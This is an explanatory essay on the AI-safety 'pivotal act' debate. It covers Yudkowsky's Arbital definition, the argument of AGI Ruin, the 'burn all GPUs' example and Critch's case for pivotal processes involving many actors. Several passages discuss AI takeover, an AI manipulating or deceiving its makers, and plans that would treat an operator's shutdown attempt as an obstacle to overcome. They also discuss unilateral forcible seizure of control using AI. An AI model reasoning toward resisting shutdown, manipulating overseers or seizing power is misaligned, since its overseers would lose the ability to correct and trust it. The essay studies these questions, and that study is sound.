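# The Pivotal Act Debate and the Question of What a Successful AI Transition Would Look Like

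## What "pivotal act" means and where the term came from

In discussions of the risks from advanced AI, a pivotal act is an action that ensures a good long-term outcome for humanity or makes one much more likely. Most people use the term more narrowly, for an action, usually carried out with the help of a powerful AI, that stops anyone anywhere from building an AI that would destroy humanity. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The standard definition is in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Yudkowsky's reference site, Arbital. The term is now common in AI safety, and people argue about it partly because they mean different things by it.

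### The terms around it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do, though people disagree about exactly where the line falls. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in virtually every field. For the pivotal act debate, these labels matter less than whether an AI is capable enough to wreck humanity's future or to secure it.

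Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend. The standard in this debate is much lower than perfect values. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky asks only for an AI that can do some enormous piece of engineering without killing everyone, and doesn't require exact human values or mathematical proofs of safety. He thinks the field is not on course to achieve even that.

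The acute risk period is the time when someone could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. A pivotal act, in the usual sense, is whatever ends that period.

Much then depends on the type of AI used. A task AI carries out limited orders from people, each of which takes a bounded amount of effort to complete. A sovereign AI acts on its own judgement to bring about good outcomes and need not obey its makers. *Task AGI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, gives several reasons why a task AI might be easier to make safe. A task AI can stop and ask its users what they meant. It needs only as much power as the task demands, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Describing one job properly, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, should also be easier than describing everything people value. The entry says this would move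 the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

A task AI creates a moral hazard because somebody controls a very powerful tool for as long as it runs, whereas the makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly while they are building it. The name "task AI" can also mislead. A commenter on Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* at first pictured a machine with no autonomy, but the term means an agent that may act quite independently and stops once it has done enough.

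### The definition on Arbital

Arbital defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Their opposites are existential catastrophes, which make a large negative difference over the same span. Almost everything people do, including much that is admirable, makes no visible difference on that scale and so doesn't qualify as pivotal.

Yudkowsky expected people to stretch the term, so the entry labels it "guarded" and spends much of its length explaining how they might do so. Suppose a funder worried about human extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher wants to write a paper on robotic trucks and unemployment because it is certain to be finishable. The researcher therefore argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile to each other, and hostile countries are more likely to race for dangerous AI. Even if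 each step is sound, unemployment among truckers is only one of thousands of influences on the world economy, so the paper would not reduce the danger.

A more technical example of the same point is an AI confined so tightly that it can only produce machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance. It would advance mathematics, which alignment research uses, but there is no obvious way to save the world by learning that particular theorems are provable, and the AI would be one more contribution to a large common pool. The entry adds that if someone found a use for the AI that did change the situation, MIRI would treat it as a high priority.

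By comparison, an AI could copy fifty researchers' minds into computers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each of them about 27 years of working time per calendar day. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, so the act does not guarantee a win. It still counts as pivotal because without it there would be only ordinary researchers, racing everybody else at ordinary speed.

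The entry also compares the situation to dealing from a deck of cards in which a few aces stand for superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game. A joker that permanently kept aces from appearing would matter enormously, though it might not be good. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal even though the dealing went on. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. The analogy is meant to show that consumer demand for voice assistants is no reason to stop worrying about general AI, since assistants are ordinary cards and dealing more of them does not remove the aces from the deck.

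| Arbital's verdict | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pivotal | Enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than anyone unenhanced; a limited task AI that copies human minds into computers and runs them at something like AI speed; a task AI that prevents every hostile superintelligence with acceptable collateral damage; a task AI whose nanotechnology gives its operators a direct route to one of these |
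| Borderline | A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies; a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 |
| Not pivotal | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis; a very expensive and unreliable gain of 5 IQ points; making a billion dollars on the stock market |

The definition sets no threshold between the card worth one percentage point and the card worth eighty. Arbital more or less concedes this when it says that people need the category only because they lack solid numbers for the effect of each action.

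The entry also connects pivotal acts to the "task AI", a limited kind of AI. An AI that can do nothing important is trivially safe, and the entry's example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The hard part of building a task AI is therefore finding a pivotal act that it could perform without the abilities that make an AI most dangerous.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that one actor might use a technological lead to settle everyone's future is older than the term "pivotal act". In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. This could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligence or even a moral code that everyone enforced. The idea attracted him because a singleton could solve problems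 that rival powers cannot, above all arms races. He also warned that a bad singleton would have no rivals to overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example, as other states can when one state goes bad.

Bostrom comes close to describing a pivotal act in one passage of that paper, where he observes that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to keep others from catching up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage and defined it as an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. A pivotal act seems to require less, since the actor has to prevent only one thing everywhere and need not govern the rest of life. It is harder to say whether anyone could do that without acquiring most of the power needed for world domination.

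In a fundraising statement, MIRI (2017) made the idea part of a strategy, which it worked out backwards from a good future. MIRI argued that humanity should eventually work out what the best long-run future is, but that nobody can yet say much about it with confidence, and rushing to lock in an answer would probably lead to catastrophic mistakes. Humanity therefore first needs a stable period in which to think, and to reach one, somebody must use some new technology to end the acute risk period. MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology in time was to have task-directed AGI do a small set of concrete science and engineering jobs. The developers should therefore build an aligned AGI with no more ability than those jobs require, which calls for a project with a large lead, tight security, trustworthy leadership and a real understanding of how its system works. MIRI did not believe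 that any such project existed. It presented this strategy as the most plausible story of success and allowed that there were others.

The pseudonymous writer Raemon, in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the Arbital entry for the term to 2015 but recalls hearing people discuss it only from 2020. The term then spread quickly when MIRI published a series of long online conversations in late 2021. In the first, Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that even in the best case, there would be a window of three months to two years in which only a few actors had AGI. During that window, he said, somebody would have to "flip the gameboard", or one of the many actors who came next would destroy the world. He used melting all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, as a stand-in for the act, adding that he did not actually plan to do it.

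### How the meaning moved

Until November 2021, the word "pivotal" covered catastrophes as well. An AI taking over the universe and an AI saving it were both pivotal events, because either would decide the long-term outcome. This made it hard to ask even simple questions, such as how difficult a pivotal act is. Destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, so the answer depended on which kind the speaker meant. The Arbital entry then changed, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to the present usage, in which only good events count.

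The term's everyday meaning kept changing. Raemon suspects that most people picked it up from context, often the example of melting GPUs, and never read the Arbital entry. According to *What are "pivotal acts"?* on AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk, the term now typically refers to a unilateral action, taken with powerful AI, that delays AI progress or limits who can build dangerous systems. The most extreme version is one AI company forcibly shutting down all the others. The researcher Andrew Critch means something like this in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) when he objects to relying on a single agent-like entity for the whole change. The Arbital definition doesn't require a company or force, and the first example in its list, enhanced human intelligence, doesn't require an AI.

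People have also stretched the term in the other direction. Raemon complains that some call anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades a pivotal act. According to a reply under the post, a delay can qualify, but only if it comes with some way of turning the extra years into a good outcome.

Because the term has two senses, people easily talk past each other. Someone using the broad sense will find "we need a pivotal act" almost a truism, since the danger has to end somehow. Someone using the narrow sense hears a proposal for a private company to overpower its rivals, and recoils. The first person then mistakes this reaction for a refusal to face the danger. Johannes C. Mayer wrote *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023) out of frustration with this confusion. He counts a global institution that effectively regulates AI as a pivotal act, as well as an article so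 clear that nobody who read it could build a misaligned AGI by accident. But he grants that keeping misaligned AGI from ever arising takes a great deal of control over the world, whoever or whatever exercises it, so people who hear "takeover" have some reason to.

When a commenter objected that "act" implies a single deed, Mayer answered that any series of steps can be given one name and so become one action. This is logically fine, but it removes the meaning that the critics were objecting to. Ten years of treaties and research by hundreds of institutions would also be an act, and people would need new terms to argue about whether one actor should do the job alone.

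Another commenter, replying to Raemon, would drop the term altogether, arguing that it artificially divides a continuous range of actions and nudges people towards heroics, when complex systems mostly become safe in other ways. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defence that keep failures from spreading. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but nobody would design a safety programme around that. The commenter would rather look for forces, such as commercial incentives or useful theory, that push steadily in a good direction. *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) draws the same contrast, between "steering forces" and "pivotal acts", and links it to a disagreement over how smoothly AI will develop.

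A defender of the term answered that a general rule about complex systems cannot establish whether AGI is an exception, and that no smooth process is making the world safe without deliberate action. The objection does identify a weakness, because forty actions worth one percentage point each would raise the odds from 50% to 90%, yet none would be pivotal by Arbital's test. But it gives no reason to think that forty such actions exist. Raemon, who has some sympathy with the objection, points out that many helpful-sounding plans would leave the world in the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them at once.

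Better definitions would resolve some of this disagreement, but they would not settle whether a government, a company or anyone else should attempt a pivotal act, alone or with others, or what a successful one would be for.

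## The case for one decisive act

The best-known argument for a pivotal act is in points 4 to 9 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), an essay that lists reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In these points, Yudkowsky explains why he thinks humanity can't avoid this danger by holding back from building AGI or by building only harmless AI.

### The premises

Here is the argument in order, with a note on whether each premise is about engineering or politics.

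1. A sufficiently capable AGI kills everyone if its makers have failed to align it, so nobody gets a second try. (Engineering.)
2. Chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. Two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. (Mostly engineering.)
3. If the leaders all hold back, they only postpone the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole Earth. (Politics.)
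4. People can't stop the followers by the means they already have, or they could do it today. (Politics.)
5. An AI too weak to be dangerous can't stop the followers either. (Both.)

Therefore, while only one or a few projects have AGI, somebody must align a powerful enough AI and use it to stop all the other projects.

The claim about second tries comes from earlier in the essay, but the rest depends on it. *On AGI Ruin*, by the blogger Zvi, reduces the essay to a similar short list and emphasizes that AGI will arrive roughly on schedule whether or not anyone has learned to make it safe. Building AGI also takes a smaller share of the world's computing power over time. Yudkowsky's usual example of a follower was Facebook's AI lab, whose leaders openly scorned worries about AGI. If a careful company builds a harmless system and stops there, it has not prevented Facebook from building a dangerous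 one.

A later section examines the evidence on how long a leader would stay ahead. The claim that restraint only delays the danger is easier to challenge with history. When Ngo and Yudkowsky compared AGI with nuclear weapons in a later conversation, Ngo suggested that a pessimist in the 1930s would have expected people to be building bombs in their back yards within thirty years of the first one, with governments too incompetent to stop them. Ngo could not think of a compelling reply anyone could have made at the time, yet the pessimist would have been wrong.

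Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but attributed this to features that AI lacks. Uranium is not available in every country, centrifuges remained hard to build, and the few great powers had no interest in letting the technology spread. He thought AGI, unlike a nuclear weapon, would be something like a machine that produces more gold the further its owner turns it up, until at some unmarked setting it ignites the atmosphere. Everyone who had it would therefore be tempted to turn it up a little further.

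Yudkowsky conceded that the great powers could keep AGI locked up for seven years if it carried no such temptation, its dangerous settings were clearly labelled, and governments controlled all the chips used for training. He thought they could do so even while better software cut the hardware it needed by a factor of 44, a rate Ngo had taken from an OpenAI study of past progress. After that, he worried that a new kind of AI might run on so little hardware that governments would have to control individual GPUs. He usually allows only three months to two years, and he granted the longer period only for an AGI without the features that worry him most.

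The premise about restraint also includes an exception for a complete worldwide halt. Yudkowsky mentioned this possibility in 2022 but set it aside. MIRI now favours pursuing a halt by treaty.

### What "burn all GPUs" is for

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which an AI designs self-replicating nanomachines that spread through the open air and melt any graphics processors they find. He doesn't advocate this, and thinks it would be a poor choice even for someone who could do it. The machines would have to cope with the complexity of the real world, which would give their designers more chances to make mistakes.

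Yudkowsky uses the example of burning all the GPUs to show roughly how capable he thinks an AI would have to be to stop every other project. He calls it a "mild overestimate". If it weren't an overestimate, burning the GPUs would be the smallest act that worked, and he would have to recommend it. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind. It would be easier to align an AI to do this, but the act was just as far outside the Overton window, the range of politically respectable ideas. He did not say what it was, so nobody else can check whether a milder act exists or how much power it would take.

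In a comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky gave another reason for choosing something so alarming. He wanted to be frank about how frightening such acts are, because a plan can sound gentler just by being vague. He asked what violence countries would face if they refused to let their computers be monitored. That is a fair question for anyone who proposes worldwide monitoring, but it applies equally to the act he keeps to himself.

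Taken literally, Yudkowsky's example of nanomachines melting GPUs would require more than a single event. Factories would replace the melted chips, so he specifies that the nanomachines would also have to prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. Critics answered that ordinary processors can do much of the same work. Chip designers could also study what the nanomachines detect and disguise new hardware. Whoever controlled the nanomachines could presumably keep adapting them, but that would make the act a permanent system of enforcement.

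The example is also a test for alignment proposals. Yudkowsky advises asking how any method for making AI safe would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Often the method works only for an AI that couldn't do anything on that scale. If it does allow for an AI that powerful, it usually no longer makes the AI easy to align.

In one such case, Ngo imagined an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, but said that anyone could describe the real world to the AI as its next hypothetical, and it would then be as dangerous as the AI Ngo was trying to avoid. He said he could easily write a safe program that printed a message telling Ngo to save the world, but it would be useless because Ngo wouldn't know how. A useful plan has to contain something that people couldn't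 work out for themselves, and Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from the reasoning needed to find it.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the conversation, tried to explain why such a plan would be dangerous no matter who or what wrote it. A plan that steers history towards one narrow outcome, despite accidents and opposition, needs ways to get back on course after every disturbance. An operator who tries to switch the AI off or change its goal is one more disturbance. The designers therefore want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except the designers themselves, but a general ability to overcome obstacles doesn't include that exception.

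Ngo replied that training might produce an AI that gave 99% of its thought to the problem and 1% to manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky answered that 1% is enough for an AI that designs nanomachines to kill everyone. Ngo also thought that the first AGIs might be superhuman but, like people, not such relentless planners, and that these early systems mattered most. Yudkowsky thought that such systems would be too weak to carry out a pivotal act.

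Earlier in the conversation Ngo had complained that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default". This seems at least partly right as a criticism of the test, because a proposal passes only if it could, on its own, support an act that saves the world. A method that made AI moderately safer, or gave governments better warning, would fail even if several such measures together were enough. Yudkowsky would answer that nobody has shown such a combination to be enough, and nobody in the conversation had.

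### Whether a weak pivotal act could exist

A weak pivotal act is one that an AI could carry out while still too weak to be dangerous. Such an act would remove most of the difficulty, but Yudkowsky flatly denies that one exists. He argues that people can't stop AGI projects today because their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. An AI that changed this would have to do things that people couldn't work out how to do, and such an AI would not be safe merely because it was weak. As an example of an act that would fall short, he imagines someone setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything, which he thinks would be "cool" but would not stop Facebook from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source group from doing so a year later.

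Critch, who opposes planning for pivotal acts, quotes this claim in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and agrees with it. The two disagree about what follows from it.

A single example would refute the claim, but it would have to involve an AI weak enough that a mistake with it wouldn't kill everyone, and an act that would keep any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. In the conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky named several discoveries that would have changed his mind, or at least his priorities.

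One was a use for pure mathematics, which Arbital's theorem-proving AI lacks. In this hypothetical, aliens offer an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Yudkowsky thought that a "shallow" AI might find the proof by combining huge numbers of memorised patterns with a deep search, without ever learning to reason generally about the world. Ngo predicted that shallow methods would succeed at mathematics, as they had at Go. But AI can't supply a weak pivotal act in this way, however good it becomes at mathematics, until somebody finds a real theorem whose proof would stop the followers.

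Another was an act that required only analyzing existing data, such as the records of a particle collider that the AI had neither built nor run. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be meaningfully less dangerous than doing science, because the AI would not have to plan experiments or affect the world to learn about it. But he couldn't think of a pivotal act that could be done this way.

The most practical possibility involved nanotechnology. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well and has no ability to take over the world. Yudkowsky said a later AlphaFold could perhaps be used to design nanomachines safely if that were the same kind of problem, but he doubted it was. Inventing nanotechnology would mean forming new concepts, working out which questions to ask and planning how to answer them, in a field where experiments are expensive and simulation is not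 good enough to provide training data. He asked why an AI that could do all this would fail to notice that the world contains people. In *AGI Ruin* he compares this to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because the skills are so close that training one also produces the other.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the question in their later exchange, Ngo found the account of nanotechnology fairly persuasive but expected people to find ever cleverer ways of getting useful work out of narrow systems. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not completely rule out a skilful AI scientist that had 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but said he would be very surprised to see one.

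Others have looked for a counterexample with less success. The forum post *Is this a pivotal weak act?* proposed creating bacteria that break down metal. A commenter replied that bacteria can't live on solid metal, and that Yudkowsky presumably did not mean to count acts that make civilisation collapse. There are obvious ways to stop AI research by destroying civilisation, so an act is only of interest if it leaves a working world behind.

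Yudkowsky first asks for an act that prevents disaster "a year later", but a few sentences on he describes it as preventing any other AGI from coming into existence. The second task is much harder, and showing that no weak AI could do it leaves open whether one could delay disaster by a year, and then perhaps by another.

He also moves quickly from the fact that people can't stop AGI now to the conclusion that they lack the intelligence to do it. They may instead be unconvinced, or unable to trust one another, and a modest AI might help with that. In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team went through the essay point by point in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. This claim was one of those that divided them most. Some agreed with it if the standard was to prevent any other AGI from existing. One disagreed and thought there might be engineering solutions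 that didn't need a broadly capable agent, or any new AI at all.

### Less destructive candidates

The act has to be powerful, but it need not be violent. The most common candidate is whole-brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in enough detail for a computer to run it as a working mind. The AI would have to work out how to scan a brain finely enough, what each part does, and how to reproduce it in software. It might need advanced nanotechnology for the scanning, but it would not need to run the world or persuade anyone.

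Arbital's version has fifty copied researchers, and others imagine thousands of copies of the best available thinkers. The copies could do alignment research, or monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene before one did something dangerous. Intervening in a few places would do far less damage than destroying every GPU.

The copies might still fail to solve alignment. If they acted as guards, somebody would have to give them the authority and the physical means to intervene, which brings back the political problem. Emulation also probably requires experiments on real brains, which take time however clever the AI is, so a dangerous AGI could well arrive first.

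To enhance human intelligence, the AI would have to discover which changes to genes or brains make people much smarter without harming them, and find a way to make those changes. If AGI is only a few years off, people would probably be too slow to do this without AI. Changes to embryos would take about twenty years to produce working scientists, so the act would fit into a two-year window only if it worked on adults, or if something else was already holding the followers back.

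Enhancement would produce people better able to solve alignment, or to see the danger and organise a response, but it would not itself stop anyone from building AGI. The enhanced people would still have to do that work, and they would need to be much smarter than today's best researchers. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he couldn't think of anything someone barely smarter than a human could do to change the situation, apart from building a friendly AI directly, which he had already tried to arrange.

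Ngo offered some different kinds of candidates, including having AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than nanotechnology, though it sounds safer, because the AI would have to write AI code and might have to model human psychology in great detail. An AI that people could trust with that job would already be close to fully aligned.

Another proposal was to monitor every AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint project without suspecting each other of racing in secret. Yudkowsky replied that countries don't behave like that, and that any monitoring they would accept would fail once the know-how had spread. He added that the AI would do very little of the work in this plan.

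Ngo also suggested arguments, demonstrations or proofs strong enough to frighten the main decision-makers into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky took this to mean superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst ability to try to align. That answer is too quick, because a demonstration can persuade people by showing them something true. An AI caught deceiving its makers might convince people even if it had no skill at persuasion. Whether leaders would then act is a political question, and neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky claimed much expertise in politics.

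### How little alignment the plan requires

Aiming for one act makes the alignment problem smaller, since a task AI needs only to finish its job, stop, and leave people alive to decide everything else. Yudkowsky would accept an AI that could carry out the act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He would prefer better odds, but he accepts these because he thinks the problem is so hard. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain extinction to anything less, and that a team that managed it could probably bring the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort.

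Soares uses the same threshold to define a "safe" AGI, and compares the problem to designing a circuit that works partly by chance. Once a circuit gives the right answer 51% of the time, engineers can usually make it far more reliable, for instance by running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer. A commenter asked whether two such AGIs, deployed in parallel universes with minor random differences, would then have only a 25% chance of both killing more than a billion people. Repetition helps when errors are independent. If the 50% instead reflects doubt about whether the whole method works, the two AGIs will probably either both succeed or both fail, so the comparison doesn't apply. Soares may mean only that a method good enough for even odds is likely to be close to a much better one, which is plausible but isn't supported by the circuit example.

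The low standard applies only to an AI that can also do the job, since people can already build AIs that won't destroy the world. To keep a more powerful AI within bounds, Yudkowsky would stop it from thinking about almost everything. He told Ngo that a workable solution would probably be 98% keeping the AI away from dangerous subjects the task doesn't require, and 2% letting it think about the one it does require without finding a strategy that kills its operators. Developers could also limit how much the AI attends to at once, and raise the limit slowly, no further than the task demands. He didn't think these measures would make the AI safe, even in combination. Such limits can fail, and he recalled a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens, or fragments of text, that could then handle about 4,000.

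The plan makes alignment harder in one respect, because developers can't rehearse the act. Other people would notice before developers could make a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs. Whatever keeps the AI safe in training has to keep working when the AI first does something far more powerful. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its design actively prevents a meltdown. One of the DeepMind researchers asked why developers should rely on safety carrying over from training, when they could train the AI directly for what they want in dangerous conditions. Yudkowsky answers in the essay that a mistake in those conditions kills the people meant to correct it.

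### The political premises

After the later exchange, Soares identified two main disagreements between Ngo and Yudkowsky. One was whether AI would quickly go from harmless to frightening as it learned to reason more generally, and do so before weaker systems had ended the acute risk period. The other was how easily people could end that period through politics, or with harmless AI alone. The conversations cover the engineering question at length and the political one much less. Ngo said forming concrete plans for governance would take a long time, and he preferred to discuss how minds work.

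The DeepMind alignment team disagreed with Yudkowsky largely over politics. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, its members broadly accepted that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that an AI's abilities spread beyond the tasks its makers intend. They also agreed that somebody has to end the acute risk period. But the need for a pivotal act, in the sense of a sudden, unilateral move by a few people, was among the claims they rejected most. One member thought that cooperation among Western AI companies was feasible and might be enough, or at least buy time. Another suggested using narrow AI to help people cooperate.

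Yudkowsky's premise that people could act today if they could act at all may not hold. Ngo expected AI to create great wealth and useful science before it became dangerous, and expected people to take AGI much more seriously as a result. A measure that no government would consider in 2021 might then become possible without superhuman help. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world, which would leave governments only a little time to change their minds.

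Yudkowsky's plan also faces a political problem. He has said that even with alignment solved, he doesn't see how anyone would get into a position to carry out a pivotal act, because he expects no current owner of a leading AI company, and no government with power over one, to go along with it knowingly. The best he could suggest was that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, form a secret team or make an emergency pact with Singapore. A critic objected that the nearest major power would be tempted to seize the AI and the team, and that a small state would be in no position to refuse after destroying so much of other people's property. Someone replied that Singapore would be harder to threaten if it had an ally that could find and melt any object on Earth. Yudkowsky considers this problem much less impossible than alignment, but he doesn't know how to solve it. In *Pivotal act intentions*,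 Critch argues that merely planning such an act harms the institutions that plan it.

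## The case for change made by many actors

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could kill everyone and that humanity must change course to prevent it, but he denies that one company should make the change by itself. He can accept that the world needs one enormous change, such as a global system for shutting down dangerous AI, provided that many institutions build it. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, denies that any single act needs to be pivotal, whoever carries it out. He thinks the danger could shrink through many separate improvements, none of them decisive alone.

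### What the intention does before the act

Critch's *Pivotal act intentions*, published in April 2022, discusses plans in which an institution sets out to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, or to find an ally who will. His definition of force includes any violation, or threatened violation, of private property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt. The AGI might erase competitors' data, send out tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or run mass media campaigns until the law closed them down. It might also demonstrate what it could do to give its owners bargaining power. Critch had heard the argument for such plans from dozens of people. At least a dozen meant it, and others joked about it in ways that an outsider could easily take seriously.

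Critch thinks such a plan does harm for years before anyone can carry it out, starting with hiring. The institution needs staff who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. These people find it hard to work in good faith with outsiders, and other institutions stop wanting to work with them. Distrust then spreads within the team as it grows, because its members no longer know one another well, and a recruit who voices ordinary doubts starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, written two months later, Critch adds that a chief executive who employs people willing to break the law for the greater good has to wonder whether one of them will leave with a thumb drive and use the AGI against the company.

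If the team gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it at once, before competitors can stop them or prepare a defence. Yudkowsky himself says a mistake at this point would kill everyone, so it is the worst time to hurry.

Competitors will probably hear about the plan, because staff move between AI companies and talk. They will then have more reason to get to AGI first, both to keep some control over the future and to apply their own ideas about safety. They may also fear for their lives, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure people. Critch expects frightened and desperate companies to take more risks.

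Governments could react in much the same way. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it may not be technically possible for the United States to use powerful AI to shift the balance of power dramatically in its favour. But rival states may take extreme preventive action anyway if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat. The United States might therefore make itself safer by showing that it would not use AI to threaten other nations' survival. On this reasoning, a company's plan could do harm even if the company could never carry it out.

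Critch predicts these harms but gives no examples of an institution that suffered them. The prediction about racing is plausible, but the size of the effect is hard to judge because AI companies already have commercial reasons to race. He also reported that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to be planning a pivotal act, so in 2022 he was mostly warning about something that had not happened.

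One commenter thought a company's attitude toward pivotal acts would make almost no difference. On this view, a company with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would talk the company out of a bad pivotal act or into a good one. Competitors can work this out too, so they have no reason to care what the company says beforehand. But competitors would have to trust, years in advance, that the AGI would be aligned and that its owners would listen to it, while the company was telling its recruits that it might one day need to destroy everyone else's computers.

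### The gap in the argument

Critch also thinks the usual argument for the plan is invalid. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction. He nearly accepts that one of the other projects will probably build an unsafe AGI if the first group to build a safe one allows them to continue, but he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows". Advocates conclude that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch says this doesn't follow, because an AI's maker doesn't have to do everything itself.

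He suggests that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI. It can show these to neutral, influential people who had not believed they were possible or had not found them worrying. Those people can then help bring in regulation. The company may still contribute advice and technology, but it does not make all the judgements or enforce them.

This is logically right, because the need for someone to stop unsafe projects doesn't show that the leading company must do it. But the people he criticises may not have overlooked the alternative. One commenter, who wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan," thought they were just much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, and asked what good it does to call something the UN's job if nobody can convince the UN to care.

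John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the same objection using the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. People had ideas for regulating it and frightening demonstrations of what it could do, yet the world had not banned it. Wentworth expected AI to be harder to regulate because its worst problems are harder to notice than a plague and because, unlike gain-of-function research, it has a giant industry behind it.

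Another commenter was a little more hopeful. A shock such as COVID-19 may change officials' priorities, even if it doesn't make them wiser, and anyone who has prepared for it can then get a lot done. A company that already had vaccine factories, supply chains and trial designs in place in 2020 would have found it much easier to get rapid approval. If AI is similar, a proposal that gets no support today may still be worth writing.

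Wentworth's more basic complaint was that Critch lists the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how others would react. Critch answered that people who analyse only the act ignore the effects that intending it has beforehand. Wentworth is right that Critch doesn't make the comparison, but Wentworth doesn't make it either. His claim of a hundredfold or greater improvement is also a large one, given that Yudkowsky himself sees no way for anyone to get into a position to carry out the plan.

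### Who should hold the off switch

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computers quickly in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation was developing one unsafely. Electromagnetic pulses, which burn out electronics, would be much better than bombs or brainwashing. But he rejects the idea that AGI developers should plan to build these tools. A company that used AGI to invade other people's property would add the risk that the AGI was deceiving it. Even before then, the plan would cause the racing and fear he describes.

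This division of labour would help, though it wouldn't remove the fear. If Critch's list of emergencies includes a reckless nation, that nation will see the tools as weapons aimed at it, much as one would expect from Patell and Guest's argument. Unlike a private company planning in secret, a public body could at least state in advance when it would use the tools and answer to someone for the decision.

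In his second post, Critch calls for a "pivotal outcome", a change in the world large enough to make it safe from unsafe AGI, however it comes about. He wants it reached through a "pivotal process", which consists of many acts by many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Critch admits that the example needs much more detail and asks readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that it would be enough. If one institution imposed the system on everybody, that would be a pivotal act. Creating it would instead be a pivotal process if some states and companies designed the emitters and others separately installed them in their own territory.

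He considers the process safer because it can change the world piece by piece. It may also be easier, since nobody alarms others by trying to transform the world alone, and no company has to staff itself with people who think like villains. He doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

Yudkowsky replied that the example implicitly requires a world government. He asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether superhuman AGIs would have to rewrite the world's software until attackers couldn't exploit even flaws in memory chips. He also asked who would run the "world global dictatorship" behind the emitters, whether drones would kill political leaders who opposed it, and what would keep it friendly to its citizens.

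The word "dictatorship" assumes what is in dispute, because Critch wants to divide control among many states. But control can be divided only among states that agree to it, and those states must either force monitoring on the rest or leave them unmonitored, in which case an unsafe AGI could be built there. Critch doesn't say which they should do, so it is hard to tell how much gentler his process would be than the pivotal act he objects to.

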